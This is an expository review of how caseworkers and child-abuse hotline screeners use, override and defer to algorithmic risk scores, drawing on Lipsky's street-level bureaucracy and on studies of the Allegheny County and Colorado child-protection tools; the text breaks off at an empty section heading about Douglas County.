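# Frontline discretion and professional standards as a check on algorithmic decision tools

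## Frontline discretion, decision tools and the ways workers respond to them

Frontline workers, such as caseworkers, police officers, judges and nurses, apply rules to individual people. They have some discretion, which is the freedom to choose among the permitted decisions in a case. Many now exercise it while using a decision tool, which is software that gives a score, category, ranking or recommendation about a case. A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is an override.

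Suppose a neighbour calls a child-abuse hotline to report that the boy next door has missed a lot of school. The worker hears nothing that points to danger and is ready to close the report without a visit. Then the screen shows a risk score of 20, which is high. The worker can send someone to the house, close the report, or go back through the file to look for whatever raised the score. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) quotes a social worker in a similar situation. A score of 20 on a case she had decided to leave alone "makes me think again a little bit about it", though it may not change the decision.

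Agencies expect the score to draw attention to a history that nobody could read through during a phone call. They also expect the worker to notice when the score is wrong, which some laws now make a duty. The second expectation is harder to meet. It assumes that the worker has time to look, is free to act, and knows something about the case that the tool's data leave out.

### Why frontline work keeps its discretion

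The standard account of this freedom is still *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Lipsky (1980). Researchers took the term "street-level bureaucrats", meaning frontline workers in public service, from him. His central claim is that these workers' decisions together become the policy that citizens actually get. A legislature can set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but whether an applicant gets public housing can depend on whether a clerk finds the file.

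Lipsky gave several reasons why agencies cannot simply abolish discretion. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme, and others call for attention to the person. No police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. People want a judge to be impartial but also to consider what is unusual about a defendant, and a fixed rule cannot provide both. Discretion also sustains workers' self-regard and clients' belief that workers can do something for them. Writing more rules does not remove the need for discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so extensive and changed so often that staff could consistently follow only the most basic of them.

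Managers keep trying to narrow frontline workers' discretion because they answer for results and costs. Workers have large caseloads and too little time, so they develop shortcuts that the agency never approved. Those who expect to make critical judgements also tend to regard limits on those judgements as illegitimate, and they find ways round them.

In two of Lipsky's examples, workers bent a rule to help people they felt responsible for, but only the first rule deserved to be bent. American veterans' hospitals barred doctors from treating outpatients, except for tests and similar care before an expected admission. Few of the patients listed for this pre-admission care ever entered the hospital. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care openly, the list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. Lipsky inferred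 that the doctors had been using the exception to treat people as they thought right. The second rule was adopted by Boston's housing authority in 1968 to integrate its projects racially, and it limited applicants to offers in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to look after their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Other people's files went missing, project managers failed to report vacancies, and the plan did not work.

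### From the counter to the system designer

Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to machines. Two decades later Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that parts of the Dutch state had done so, using student grants and speeding fines as evidence.

Grant officials once knew many of their students and judged each one's means themselves. By the early 1980s, after years of automation, they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision, although they remained formally responsible for it. From 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected. Speeding enforcement was similarly automated in 1990. Cameras replaced officers, who might have let a driver off with a warning, and fines were fixed instead of depending on a prosecutor's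 view of the circumstances. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing could no longer get a reduction.

Automating the grants also stopped officials from deciding them on arbitrary personal judgments. One head of the old grants department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. But in Bovens and Zouridis's account, discretion moved to the people who designed the software, because they had to turn vague legal terms into code. The designers of the grants system had to interpret the law on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

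The claim is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if-then structure, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. In those fields, a designer usually chooses the data and the thresholds, and a worker still makes the decision. The grants official of the early 1980s shows the risk of that arrangement, since he had full formal responsibility but almost no part in the judgement.

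One argument for keeping a person in that position who does more than press the button comes from *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019). The paper points out that a worker who meets a new kind of case can rethink the rule before deciding, while a trained algorithm applies the boundary it already has and changes, at best, after someone corrects it. In one example, Facebook's moderators had agreed to allow pictures of breastfeeding and then had to work out whether a picture counted if the baby was not feeding. The argument rests on examples and an analogy, not on measured error rates, and the advantage is lost when the worker does not notice that the case is new.

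### What a worker can bring to a case

Professional standards are the duties, methods and values that an occupation teaches its members and can enforce on them. No supervisor can watch every encounter, so the occupation has to do some of the monitoring. Lipsky accepted this reason for relying on professional standards but doubted that they worked well in practice. He observed that doctors and lawyers tended to seek out higher-status clients and neglect poor ones, whatever their codes required. He also thought that training matters less than working conditions, and that its effects fade under pressure unless colleagues and the organisation support them.

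Citizen orientation is a worker's disposition to judge by the needs of the person affected rather than by the agency's rules or targets. The idea owes much to Maynard-Moody and Musheno's *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), which draws on stories that workers told about their cases. In fieldwork from 1996 to 1999, archived as *Justice in the Delivery of Government Services*, they asked American police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors how they decided what was fair and right. Workers who see themselves as agents of the state apply the law and treat discretion as something for supervisors to control, whereas those who see themselves as agents of the citizen first form a view of what the person in front of them needs or deserves, then fit the rules to it.

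The second self-image sounds kinder and often is, but a worker who judges what someone deserves can also judge against them. No worker can hold this self-image in pure form. *‘Playing the rules’*, a chapter by the same authors first printed in 2015, argues that workers cannot shed the state's role because the state gives them their power over other people. Bending rules for individuals makes some local outcomes fairer and others less fair, as it did in Boston.

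In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Zacka describes workers who slide, often without knowing it, into a one-sided idea of their job. Time pressure can push them there. In an account of the book for Rorotoko, he gives the example of a worker who must choose between hearing out a client who has begun to talk about a painful problem and cutting the story short because the waiting room is full. Workers who have come to see their job as clearing the queue have little reason to question a score that helps them do that faster.

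Much of what workers know isn't written in any code or rulebook. Experiential judgement draws on patterns learned in practice and is often hard to put into words. Snow describes two schools of thought about its value. One grew out of research on chess masters and fire commanders, who choose well without calculating every possibility because they recognise the kind of situation they are in. The other studies the errors that the same mental shortcuts produce, and its followers would replace informal judgement with algorithms wherever they can. In affective judgement, workers treat a feeling such as worry, sympathy or suspicion as evidence. A social worker's unease in a kitchen with a sticky floor and an empty fridge may be a response to something real that no database records, or it may be left over from last week's case.

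Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, also examine the agency's role. They spent eight months in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that used four tools daily, attending 55 meetings and conducting 20 interviews. They concluded that tools could support workers' discretion where the agency's procedures backed that use, but that relying heavily on tools to serve those procedures could damage discretion.

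### Four responses to a tool

Deference, in which the worker does what the tool recommends, is the response that worries lawmakers most. Deferring without checking the recommendation against the case is uncritical use, and psychologists call its mental side automation bias. This bias includes acting on a wrong recommendation and failing to act because no alert appeared.

Other workers adjust for a tool's known faults. One of Snow's interviewees used a tool whose data were out of date. She still used it to rank the children, but gave partner organisations two weeks' notice of the top-ranked names so they could bring current information to the meeting.

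Outward compliance is harder to detect. The worker opens the score, fills in the required fields and decides as she would have without it, much as the veterans' doctors kept their paperwork in order. An agency's records may then show full use of a tool that has no influence on decisions, and Snow warns that evaluations will mislead if they assume staff use a tool as instructed.

Workers who resist do so openly, by overriding the tool, complaining, refusing to use it, or pressing for it to be changed or withdrawn. Resistance can gradually become the previous response, as when another user of the tool with stale data reported the problem repeatedly, saw nothing change and stopped relying on it.

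Algorithm aversion means ignoring or discounting a tool even where it would improve the decision, and it can lead to either compliance without use or resistance. Snow cites experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people abandoned an algorithm more readily than a human adviser after the same mistake. This is plainly a bias, unlike dropping a tool because it is bad. One of the workers Snow counted as averse had gone to a school about a child the tool flagged as high risk, and learned there that the child had died.

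### Thirteen social workers

Snow's small study was among the first to ask frontline workers how they used such tools. She interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites, for about an hour each. The sites used three tools between them, one in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. At two sites, staff had not yet begun to use the tool in everyday practice, so their answers were informed guesses about how they would use it. Each interviewee also talked through three invented but realistic cases.

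Nine of the 13 people combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored the tool and one deferred to it. These figures total more than 13 because two people showed two patterns each.

Combined use did not rule out bias, since seven of the nine also showed signs of biased intuition. In one invented case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, and the interviewees learned that a nearly identical case the week before had turned out to be abuse. Several said they would now be more cautious, and some attributed this to worry. Snow concedes that learning from last week's error is not irrational in itself, but one case is weak evidence about the next.

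The finding that deference is rare calls for more caution. At least one site had told staff not to base decisions solely on the tool, so they knew the approved answer. The one person who did defer had said earlier in the interview that the tool's flags would not guide her. But when given a case with five flags, involving a child she had met and had no concerns about, she said she would investigate at once. Interviews may well miss this kind of deference, since the worker does not see it in herself. Her deference also led her to investigate rather than drop a case. Nobody in the study described the more dangerous form, which is dropping a case against their own judgement because the score was low.

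Snow found five conditions that tended to separate the workers who combined from those who ignored:

- They understood roughly what data the tool drew on and what it predicted. Training did not explain the difference, since people with the same training understood the same tool very differently.
- They acknowledged the limits of human judgement, including their own. Those who ignored the tool thought human judgement superior and objected that the tool was not right every time.
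- They saw a practical benefit, such as faster work or less chance of missing something.
- They had some opportunity to give feedback or suggest changes.
- The tool mostly confirmed what they already expected.

The last of these is a poor reason to trust a tool. It comes close to selective adherence, in which people follow a tool when it agrees with what they already believe and discount it when it does not. Years of experience, age and seniority showed no clear link with how people used the tool, though 13 interviews were unlikely to reveal one. Snow also acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that combined use produced better results for families.

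### When an override helps

Showing whether discretion helps would take a count of outcomes, because the share of recommendations that workers override can be the same whether they reduce errors or add to them. In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Workers override 80 of the 1,000. If 50 of the overrides correct an error and 30 create one, the total falls to 100 − 50 + 30 = 80 errors. If 30 correct an error and 50 create one, it rises to 100 − 30 + 50 = 120. The override rate is 8 per cent in both cases.

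The two outcomes differ in override quality, the share of overrides that turn out better than the tool's recommendation would have been. It is 62.5 per cent in the first case and 37.5 per cent in the second. With yes-or-no decisions the break-even point is one half, which is a demanding standard because the tool is right nine times in ten. Workers who picked their 80 cases at random would correct about 8 errors and create about 72, leaving 164 errors in total. To reduce errors, workers need an information advantage that lets them find the tool's mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

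The sum also counts all errors equally, although some errors at a hotline do more harm than others. Suppose the 50 corrected errors were needless home visits and the 30 new ones were children in danger whom nobody visited. If one missed child counts as much as two needless visits, the workers have removed 50 units of harm and added 60, so total harm has risen even though the number of errors has fallen. Agencies seldom have even these figures. When a worker closes a report despite a high score and no one visits, the agency may never learn what a visit would have found.

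## Child-abuse hotline screeners in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to consult when deciding whether to send someone to a family's home. The county has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. It gave outside researchers access to its records and offices, which few agencies do, so there is unusually good evidence about how workers use and override the tool.

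### From the call to the decision

State staff sort each report before it reaches the county. Reports of abuse, as state law defines it, always lead to an investigation. The rest mostly allege neglect, and the county decides whether to investigate them. A hotline screener talks to the caller, looks the family up in the county's linked records and runs the tool.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county's screening tool works. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates the report. It uses the child's birth record and records of earlier contact with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services. These records cover everyone named in the report, including the parents, other children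 in the household and the alleged perpetrator. The tool does not use race as a predictor. Each child in the home gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest.

The version in use until November 2018 also drew on public-assistance records. Its second prediction was whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and screeners saw the higher of the two scores. The county later dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

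At both ends of the scale, the software fills in a default decision. The department set out these rules in April 2024:

- If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, the notice reads "low-risk protocol" and the default is to close the report.

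A supervisor reviews every recommendation and makes the final decision. The supervisor must explicitly approve closing a high-risk report, but investigating a low-risk one needs no special approval. The extra step therefore guards more against missing a child in danger than against investigating a family unnecessarily. The investigators who go to the home never see the risk score.

### Wrong scores on the screen

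Between August 2016 and December 2017, a technical fault caused the tool to show some screeners wrong scores. Live database queries returned zeros for some nonzero values, so the tool scored some families as if parts of their history did not exist. Other inputs changed later for ordinary reasons, such as staff naming a different perpetrator as a case developed. Most of the scores shown were still correct or nearly correct.

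De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with what the screeners had seen. They excluded reports on which screeners had no choice to make, leaving 11,802. The comparison works because the fault separated the displayed score from the facts of the case. For example, two families might both have a displayed score of 13, one correctly and the other because a query lost the history that would have raised it to 19. Screeners who go by the displayed score alone will investigate both kinds of case equally often.

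Workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. Calls that should have had a mandatory flag, as the county then called its high-risk default, led to an investigation about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Investigations in the 11 to 15 band also led the county to provide services more than half of the time when the score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the time for the other families.

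Workers were plainly better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Below the top band, there was no similarly clear pattern for scores that were too high. Within it, workers investigated 66 per cent of all calls with a mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake, compared with about 45 per cent of calls overall at the time. Some of the mistakenly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway, and some of their correct scores will have fallen just short of the threshold.

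A "correct" score here is only the one the tool would have produced from the right data. The study therefore tests whether workers notice bad inputs, which is easier than noticing that a properly working tool has misjudged a family. When the tool's queries failed to fetch a history, screeners could still open the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this access and the screeners' earlier training in deciding without a score were key reasons for the result. They were unsure whether displaying the tool's inputs would have helped. Workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the file.

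After the tool was introduced, screeners investigated 71 per cent of the calls that merited a mandatory flag, up from 58 per cent, while the overall investigation rate barely changed. They based their decisions partly on the score and partly on the file or the phone call.

### What the screeners knew and what they guessed

In July 2021, researchers visited the hotline office to see how screeners did this. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes their observations and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. The workers had information that the tool lacked, largely from phone calls. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included a father who the screener knew was in jail and out of contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying things about a visiting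 relative. The tool had no record of the visit, and the workers chose to investigate.

Screeners also asked why a record existed. Repeated reports on a family tend to raise its score, but some came from separated parents reporting each other during a custody dispute. Others seemed to screeners to be cultural misunderstandings by the caller. Since 2018, the tool has factored in the type of allegation, but only through broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict".

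The workers knew much less about the tool itself. The county had deliberately told them little about how it worked, fearing that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted, so they experimented. Screeners would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running a report. Some left a family member out, ran the score, then put the person back and ran it again. Many of their conclusions were right, for example that younger children and previous reports raise the score. But workers also believed that more people on a report meant a higher score, when extra children lower it. One supervisor still described public assistance as a factor in the score almost three years after the county had removed it. Another had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change to the inputs.

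These mistakes matter because workers used their theories to decide when to discount a score. A screener who wrongly attributes a high score to family size may dismiss a warning based on something else. The secrecy also did not prevent gaming. One worker admitted to holding back when entering an allegation that the worker thought would raise the score unfairly.

Some disagreements arose because the tool predicts what will happen over the next two years, while screeners said their job was to decide whether a child was safe now. One supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old reported only for truancy, whose family history produces a high score. The supervisor and the score might both be right, since a teenager can be in no danger now and still be more likely than usual to be removed from home. Whether closing that report counts as a good override depends on whether the county wants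 its hotline to judge immediate safety or future risk, which workers and management had argued about for years.

Before the tool arrived, screeners did not normally learn what happened to a family after their recommendation, whether or not anyone investigated, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. A screener could therefore learn to recognise a custody feud through long practice and still have little idea how often she was wrong to dismiss one.

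### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Just over 13 per cent of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether workers widened or narrowed the racial gap that the scores alone would have produced. The study compared the workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The researchers chose 15 because the screen labelled such scores high risk, and because this cut-off would have led to roughly as many investigations as the workers had ordered.

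Days before the paper's presentation, the county sent the team a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the share of Black and white children investigated, as calculated in each version of the analysis.

| Who decides | Original data (Black / white) | Gap | Corrected data (Black / white) | Gap |
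|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% | 11.3 points | 50.5% / 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Scores alone, cut-off at 15 | 71.0% / 51.0% | 20.0 points | 67.9% / 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% | 9.0 points | 50.2% / 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In both versions, workers cut the gap by about 11 points compared with the scores alone, but the correction weakens one reason for choosing 15 as the cut-off. In the new data, following the scores alone would have meant investigating about 59 per cent of these children, whereas workers sent investigators to about 47 per cent. The comparison is therefore partly between a policy with more investigations and one with fewer. That is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because in the original data workers had the smaller gap at every cut-off from 10 to 20, although 15 gave one of the largest differences.

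The workers explained their decisions by the family's circumstances rather than by race. In a 2022 post for the research group GroupLens with the same title as the paper, the team quoted one worker who discounted an old prison sentence because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Others said they weighed the whole report, or adjusted for a score that they thought reflected a family's long contact with public services. Some had noticed that poor families and families from racial minorities tended to score high, but didn't know why. If Black families are more likely to have such records, discounting old or irrelevant ones will narrow the racial gap even if no one intends it. This explanation fits the pattern of disagreements better than deliberate balancing does, since workers also investigated some Black children who would not have been investigated based on the scores alone.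 Overrides may not have the same effect elsewhere. In American bail hearings, judges' overrides of a similar score widened the racial gap.

A smaller gap does not prove that decisions were better, because the children's needs may differ, so Cheng and colleagues also measured accuracy. They counted an investigation as right if the child was later removed or soon reported again, and a closed report as right if neither happened. In the original data, the scores alone were right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the scores were right for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. Workers' overrides were therefore right less than half the time in the original data and more than half the time in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was more accurate. The measure would be questionable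 even with perfect records, because investigating a family changes what happens to it afterwards.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used a different baseline, comparing 79,725 reports from before and after the county gave screeners the tool. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving only white children. The tool's introduction reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and the gap among reports with the same score by 3.1 points. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. For removals, the researchers could also use reports of abuse as a comparison group, which the tool did not affect because the county must always investigate them.

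The two findings are compatible because they compare the same practice with different alternatives. Cheng's team compared the decisions of workers who used the tool with what the scores alone would have decided. Rittenhouse's team compared them with decisions workers made before they had scores. Workers corrected much of the disparity in the scores, and the tool corrected a smaller part of the disparity in the workers' earlier decisions. Rittenhouse and her co-authors point out that the county never proposed to let the tool decide alone, so a council or a parent asking whether such a tool should be adopted needs their comparison. Cheng's is more useful for judging what the overrides contribute and what might be lost if workers stopped making them.

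The size of the tool's effect is less certain than its direction. In the corrected data from Cheng's team, the workers' gap fell by only 0.7 points after the tool arrived, but that analysis counted children instead of reports, covered fewer years and did not adjust for other changes. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else in those years affected Black and white families differently, although the earlier trends were consistent with that assumption. Two of the three researchers behind the larger estimate had a stake in the answer because the county had contracted them to build the tool, as they disclosed in a working-paper version, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023). A randomised field experiment elsewhere, *Better Together?* (2025), also found that a risk score narrowed racial gaps.

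The effect was concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default applies. The working paper suggests that the tool raised the investigation rate especially for high-risk white families. This implies that before 2016, screeners had been more willing to close a high-risk report when the family was white. A default that was harder to override made decisions on those reports more equal.

### Pressure to agree

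The hotline's managers tracked how often workers overrode the high-risk default, and according to Kawakami and colleagues, an internal analytics team held monthly meetings about it. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months. Several said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

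Every such override also required a written explanation. The designers meant this to encourage reflection and to collect reports of faulty scores. Workers found it tedious, and when they did get a reply, it tended to explain why the score had been right. Some gave up commenting. Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less than before, though nobody had measured this.

Screeners' recorded agreement with the tool therefore reflects a mixture of conviction, caution and a wish to avoid paperwork, which a monthly override rate cannot separate. Workers were good at catching errors in the displayed scores during the tool's first 17 months, but that was before years of reviews and discouraging replies. Newer screeners have never done the job without a score. Both are reasons to doubt that the office would catch as many errors now.

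Investigators also put pressure on supervisors by complaining about being sent to families who did not seem to need a visit. Supervisors could not easily explain why they had sent them, because investigators do not see the score. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators the work. Lipsky described this kind of discretion, in which the caseload influences the decision along with the child's needs.

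The order of the steps may also matter, because a screener who commits to a recommendation before seeing the score has to notice if she then changes her mind. Cheng's team describes screeners working in that order, but Kawakami's team, apparently drawing on the same visits, says they made the recommendation after seeing the score.

### Repair work at another agency

Catching a tool's mistakes takes time that agencies seldom set aside. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years studying an agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several tools themselves. When a tool worked badly, it caused problems in paperwork, procedures and decisions about families. Caseworkers had to fix these problems on top of their normal duties and under the same deadlines, which Saxena and Guha call repair work. As a result, decisions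 became less consistent.

Saxena and Guha report better outcomes for families with one simple tool, which was part of an approach to casework built around the effects of trauma. But the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. An ethnography of one agency cannot show how common either experience is, but it does identify a burden missing from the Allegheny statistics. The count of corrected scores does not include the hours workers spent correcting them or the other families who waited meanwhile.

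### The county's defence

The Department of Human Services defends the tool mainly by comparing it with what came before. Its screeners make more than 80 decisions a day and could never read all the records available to them. Without the tool, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" probably means the tool's own score applied to old reports, which would make these figures less independent of the tool than they look. The department also argues that the usual alternative, a checklist that workers fill in by hand, is more subjective and less accurate.

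The department cites the working paper by Rittenhouse and her co-authors for a 73 per cent reduction in the racial gap in removals among investigated families. The published 2026 article gives the 48 per cent figure above because it counts all reports, whether or not they were investigated. The department treats the workers' response to the faulty scores as evidence that they use the tool prudently. It acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow scores and thought their feedback was unwelcome, but does not say it will end the monthly reviews.

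In that April 2024 statement, the county said the tool was in use and announced plans to improve it. New screeners would get a training module on how it works, and the screen might show several scores for different outcomes. Staff would also get feedback on which kinds of override tend to improve or weaken decisions. The county still listed evaluations of the tool's effect on child safety as future work. In July 2026, Rittenhouse and her co-authors described the tool as still in use.

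## Two county trials of risk scores in child protection

In Allegheny County, one screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. In Colorado, most reports go to a team. A few social workers meet on weekday mornings to review the reports received since their last meeting, and they have minutes to decide whether to send someone to each family's home. Two Colorado counties gave such teams a risk score from 1 to 20 and randomly chose which discussions could include it. Random assignment removes the main weakness of Allegheny's before-and-after comparisons.

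One county is Douglas, a wealthy suburb of Denver. The other, which the researchers do not name, is among the largest in the state. A Douglas team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, while teams in the larger county usually have about five people. Each team reviews the family's history and the new report, discusses them, and has to agree on a decision.

### What the score covers and when the team sees it

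Both tools come from the Auckland research centre that developed the Allegheny tool, and like that tool, they predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. They rely heavily on the family's past contact with child protection and do not use the caller's new allegation. A child with no history can therefore get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the county must by law investigate, while a child with a long history can get a high score even when the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect.

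The score is also easy to misread, because it ranks children instead of giving a probability. In the larger county, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 per cent, 15 meant 14 per cent and 20 meant 48 per cent. So 15 looks high on a scale that ends at 20, but about six in seven children with that score would stay at home. The screens in both counties displayed these percentages, but workers seem to have talked only about the score.

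The counties showed teams the score at different times. In the larger one, a team member read it out after the team had heard the report but before the discussion. Douglas County made its teams reach a decision first. According to *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), showing the score early could save time and keep teams from fixing on a first impression, but some people feared that a team would see a high score and order an investigation without further thought. The county tried both approaches during a four-week pilot and chose to show the score after the decision.

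### Fewer injuries without more investigations

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports the trial in the larger county. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Each household kept its original random assignment if it was reported again. Teams did not have to use the score and faced no consequences for ignoring it. Their notes record a score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available.

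To find out what happened to the children, Grimon and Mills linked the county's files to hospital records from the whole state and built a harm index from six counts:

- emergency, urgent and trauma admissions
- admissions with an injury
- emergency visits that better care might have prevented
- visits connected with drugs or alcohol
- visits at which a doctor recorded maltreatment
- visits for assault or self-harm

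For each count, they measured how far a child was from the control-group average in standard deviations, a unit for how widely children typically differ. They averaged the six results with equal weight and rescaled the average. Rare events therefore have a large effect, so a visit with a maltreatment code moves the index much more than an ordinary urgent admission. Children with several kinds of visit get the worst scores.

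Access to the score lowered the average index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time (p = 0.046). Children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations above the rest, about nine times the effect of access. Injury-related admissions fell by 21 per cent, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index fell by 60 per cent. The overall rate of investigation did not rise.

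These are large benefits for a tool that cost about $280,000 over two years, but the statistical evidence for them is weaker than the headline numbers suggest. The fall in injuries has a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. All six counts fell, but none of the falls meets that threshold on its own. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, has listed the detailed hospital outcomes since September 2022, a date after the trial had ended but before the records arrived. It does not list the combined index or the analysis of the worst 1 per cent. A simpler measure, the number of distinct harm-related visits, fell by 13 per cent, with a p-value of 0.100. Removals and repeat reports did not detectably change, though the trial was too small to pick up even a large change in removals.

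The score was temporarily unavailable for 11 per cent of the children assigned to the tool, and those children fared much like the control group, which counts in the tool's favour. The trial is part of a research programme led by two people who helped to develop these tools.

### Different children, the same number of visits

Without the tool, teams investigated children at nearly the same rate across the whole range of risk scores, and the pattern barely changed when they had it. A shift toward investigating the highest-scoring children therefore doesn't explain the result.

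The teams with the score seem to have picked different children to investigate. Among children whose reports the teams closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, though this estimate is again borderline. Nobody investigated these families in either group, so the difference points to better choices about which reports to close. Investigators, who did not normally know the score, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group with the score, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

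Replacing one child on the visiting list with another in greater danger reduces total harm only if visits prevent more harm to children in greater danger. Otherwise, it just moves the more endangered children from the unvisited group to the visited one. Grimon and Mills find that harm fell most in the groups whose selection improved most, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

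To explain the better choices, the researchers examined the notes that teams typed during their discussions. They first tested whether a statistical model could predict from a note's topics if the team had access to a score. The model did only slightly better than chance, reaching about 0.55 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Word counts then showed that teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion took 15 minutes or more.

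Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up the family's history, which left the team more attention for what had changed since. For example, the team could learn from the report that a parent had just started drinking again, which the tool could not take into account. This is plausible, but the word count is a rough test of it. The list of time words includes "history", "past" and "previous", so a team that talked more about the old records, which the tool already covers, would also raise the count. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, would have reminded teams to think about the family's past.

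### How the score might have done alone

The law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score, so the trial could not include a group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills used the control group to estimate what would have happened in such a group. They ranked the children by score, marked the top 30 per cent for investigation because the teams had investigated that share, and compared this list with the teams' decisions.

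Where the two lists agreed, the researchers used the children's real outcomes. Where the team had investigated but would not have done so under the score, the researchers deliberately favoured the tool by assuming that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. Where the team had not investigated but would have done so under the score, they assumed that a visit would have reduced harm, and they tried a range of sizes for that reduction.

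Even so, teams with the score came out slightly ahead of the tool alone as long as the analysis assumed realistic benefits from a visit, though the gap is well within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills describe the people and the tool as better together than either was separately, but the evidence is weaker for the comparison with the tool alone. That comparison is an estimate, whereas the trial randomised the comparison with workers alone.

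The researchers also estimated whether a rule like Allegheny's default for high scores would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports were closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the control teams made the decision, but only 0.1 above when teams had the tool. Teams that were free to disagree with the tool had apparently found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught.

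The results on inequality are weaker still. In the control group, girls and Hispanic, Black and low-income children came to more harm than others. These gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller with the tool, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported that they were, because of a software error that has since been corrected. The sample includes only 170 Black children, about 4 per cent of the total. Among children with below-median scores, control teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, and the difference nearly vanished with the tool. But some of the groups in that comparison contain as few as 23 children. This result justifies repeating the trial in a county with more Black families, but it is much too weak to settle whether such tools reduce racial disparities.

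### Forty-one recorded meetings in Douglas County

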